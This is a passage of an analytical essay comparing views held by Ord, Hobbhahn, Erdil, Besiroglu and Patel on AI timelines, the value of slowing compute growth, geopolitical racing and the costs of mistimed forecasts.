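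Work tied to today's AI quickly loses value as the technology changes. Nine years before Ord wrote, nobody had built a Transformer. He notes that by 2035 different companies may lead, China may make its own advanced chips, and high unemployment may have made AI regulation popular. He would therefore spend less time on daily AI news and be slower to compromise to please the companies' current leaders.

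Long research projects can still be useful if AI comes early. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025) argues that people could give a half-finished research agenda to a future AI to continue, and would then depend less on the AI's own judgment about what to study. That is a good reason to write down unfinished ideas clearly. But handing over an agenda helps only if the AI is trustworthy enough to do safety research, and Hobbhahn wants to solve that problem first.

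### How far Erdil and Besiroglu think anyone can steer the future

Erdil and Besiroglu draw a different lesson from uncertainty. Besiroglu took up the economist Robin Hanson's question of what someone in the 1500s could have done to predictably improve today's world by their own standards. He thinks people today are in a worse position to improve the distant future, because he expects far more change between now and the end of technological progress than there has been since the 1500s.

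Erdil believes that economic conditions shape a society's values much more than individual campaigners do. In his account, slavery ended largely because it was less useful in industrial economies, and Russia abolished serfdom in the 1860s without British pressure. Patel objected that abolitionists had persuaded Britain to use its empire against slavery. He also cited a historian's estimate that about 20% of people under Roman control were slaves, and that slavery grew as the Roman economy matured. If so, a richer economy doesn't end slavery by itself, and Erdil needs another reason to expect economic forces to lead to good treatment of future digital minds.

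Patel's best objection was that people only need influence over the short period when AI transforms the world, not over events a thousand years away. Erdil agreed that people have more influence now than in the past, perhaps by orders of magnitude, but thought it was still small in absolute terms. Besiroglu said the answer depends on whether a few AI companies or thousands of ordinary firms bring about the change, and he expects it to be the ordinary firms.

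Erdil suggests aligning present systems with values such as disliking suffering, improving institutions in general, and building the capacity to step in later. He distrusts detailed plans. His example is that before the Second World War, the British government expected bombing to cause hundreds of thousands of casualties within weeks, and the actual number over six years was lower. Patel replies that 84,000 people died in one night of firebombing in Tokyo. Erdil's example also supports general preparation, because he says the planners underestimated, among other things, how well firefighters would cope.

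His doubts about the distant future barely weaken the case for urgent work, since his own forecast leaves a large chance that full automation will arrive early. Through Mechanize, he and Besiroglu also had an interest in concluding that delay is harmful and careful steering is futile.

Patel asked whether a one-year lead in AI could let the United States or China win a war outright. Erdil expected some arms-race pressure but doubted that a year would be enough, since even the Soviet missiles of 1970 or 1980 might still deter an attack. Ord is more worried, because if one country came close to neutralizing the other's nuclear weapons, the other would have a strong reason to strike first. Both arguments are reasons to doubt that a country could safely gain dominance by racing.

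Patel also objected that if growth depends on practical industrial knowledge, as Erdil and Besiroglu believe, China's factories should count for more than America's financial services. Besiroglu answered that the American economy is larger in dollars and that the United States and its allies control important inputs to AI. Patel's objection fits their theory of growth better than the reply does. Erdil also expects explosive growth even if only one large jurisdiction allows it, so a country that regulates alone would mainly change where growth happens.

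### What slowing compute would buy

In the running example, each order of magnitude of compute adds 10 percentage points to the probability of full automation, so a one-year halt to the usual growth of 0.7 orders of magnitude would defer about seven points of that probability. The three-month delay in Hobbhahn's scenario would defer less than two. After 2030, when compute in the example grows much more slowly, a one-year halt would defer only 1 to 1.5 points. For someone who takes current models as evidence of a nearby threshold, with a likelihood ratio of 3, a one-year halt now would defer 13 points.

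In 2026, several people proposed slowing AI development. In September, the news agency ANI reported that Amodei had called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Evaluators alone would not slow compute growth. Ord prefers a moratorium on superintelligence to a pause, because a pause ends automatically, while lifting a moratorium requires a decision. He has also considered limiting yearly gains in capability. In the example, halving compute growth to 0.35 orders of magnitude a year from 2026 to 2030 would defer 14 percentage points of probability.

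Even with a large slowdown in AI development, change can be very fast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about "Plan A", a proposed US-China agreement to slow AI, under which only 8% of Americans would still have paid work by the mid-2030s.

The seven points leave out several things that matter:

- Algorithms may keep improving. At 3-fold a year they would still add about five points during the halt, unless their progress depends on growing compute, as Erdil expects.
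- Chips may pile up. If factories keep producing while training runs stay the same size, a developer could grow by 1.4 orders the following year and recover everything. Ord suggests restricting the few companies that make chipmaking equipment if this is the worry.
- The delay may last longer than the halt. If the money for rapid growth runs out in 2030 regardless, making up the missing 0.7 orders would take five to seven years.
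- Some developers may not comply, or many may wait just below the limit, ready to race when it ends.

Delaying full automation is useful only if people are better prepared when it comes. Erdil doubts that they would be. He argues that researchers who had tried to solve alignment with the computers of 2016 would have made no progress, and that a halt today would waste ten years in the same way. But researchers today have capable models to study, which researchers in 2016 did not. Hobbhahn listed cheap monitoring methods for existing models that he thought nobody had tried very hard to make work. A halt could at least give companies time to try them.

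Erdil also thinks that delaying advanced AI by a year might lead to 100 million deaths, perhaps 200 million, that it would have prevented. At $10 million a life, 100 million deaths amount to a loss of $1,000 trillion, about ten times world output. Besiroglu's estimate is only tens of trillions of dollars, based on how much consumption people would give up to have automation a year sooner. Erdil's death toll also looks too high, because only about 60 million people now die each year from all causes.

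Ord notes that a 1% chance of extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay that causes 100 million deaths would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 1.25 percentage points to break even, and one that causes 60 million would have to lower it by about 0.75 points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction, provided they think their actions can reliably affect those generations, which Erdil and Besiroglu doubt.

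### The cost of being wrong in each direction

If people prepare for AI to arrive in the 2040s and it arrives in 2030, they will have missed the chance to secure the models or write the laws beforehand. Ord adds that the uncertainty probably won't clear until events are under way, so waiting for it to clear means choosing the bluntest measures.

Preparing for 2030 and being wrong does less harm at first, but the harm builds up. People leave training they would have needed, donors spend money that could have grown, and governments pass hasty rules that fit models nobody uses any more. People may also stop listening to the field. Ord expects some of this when 2027 ends, because many people heard of *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. He thinks most people treat a named year as the point when they may start complaining that nothing has happened. A commenter on his essay feared that the public would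 dismiss the forecasters as "tech-bro idiots" and miss the warning. The commenter would have preferred a scenario set between 2028 and 2030. Another replied that it can be prudent to warn of a serious danger even when it is less than 50% likely to come that soon.

A late date such as 2045 can also mislead officials into putting off preparation. Ord suggests telling the public that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040.
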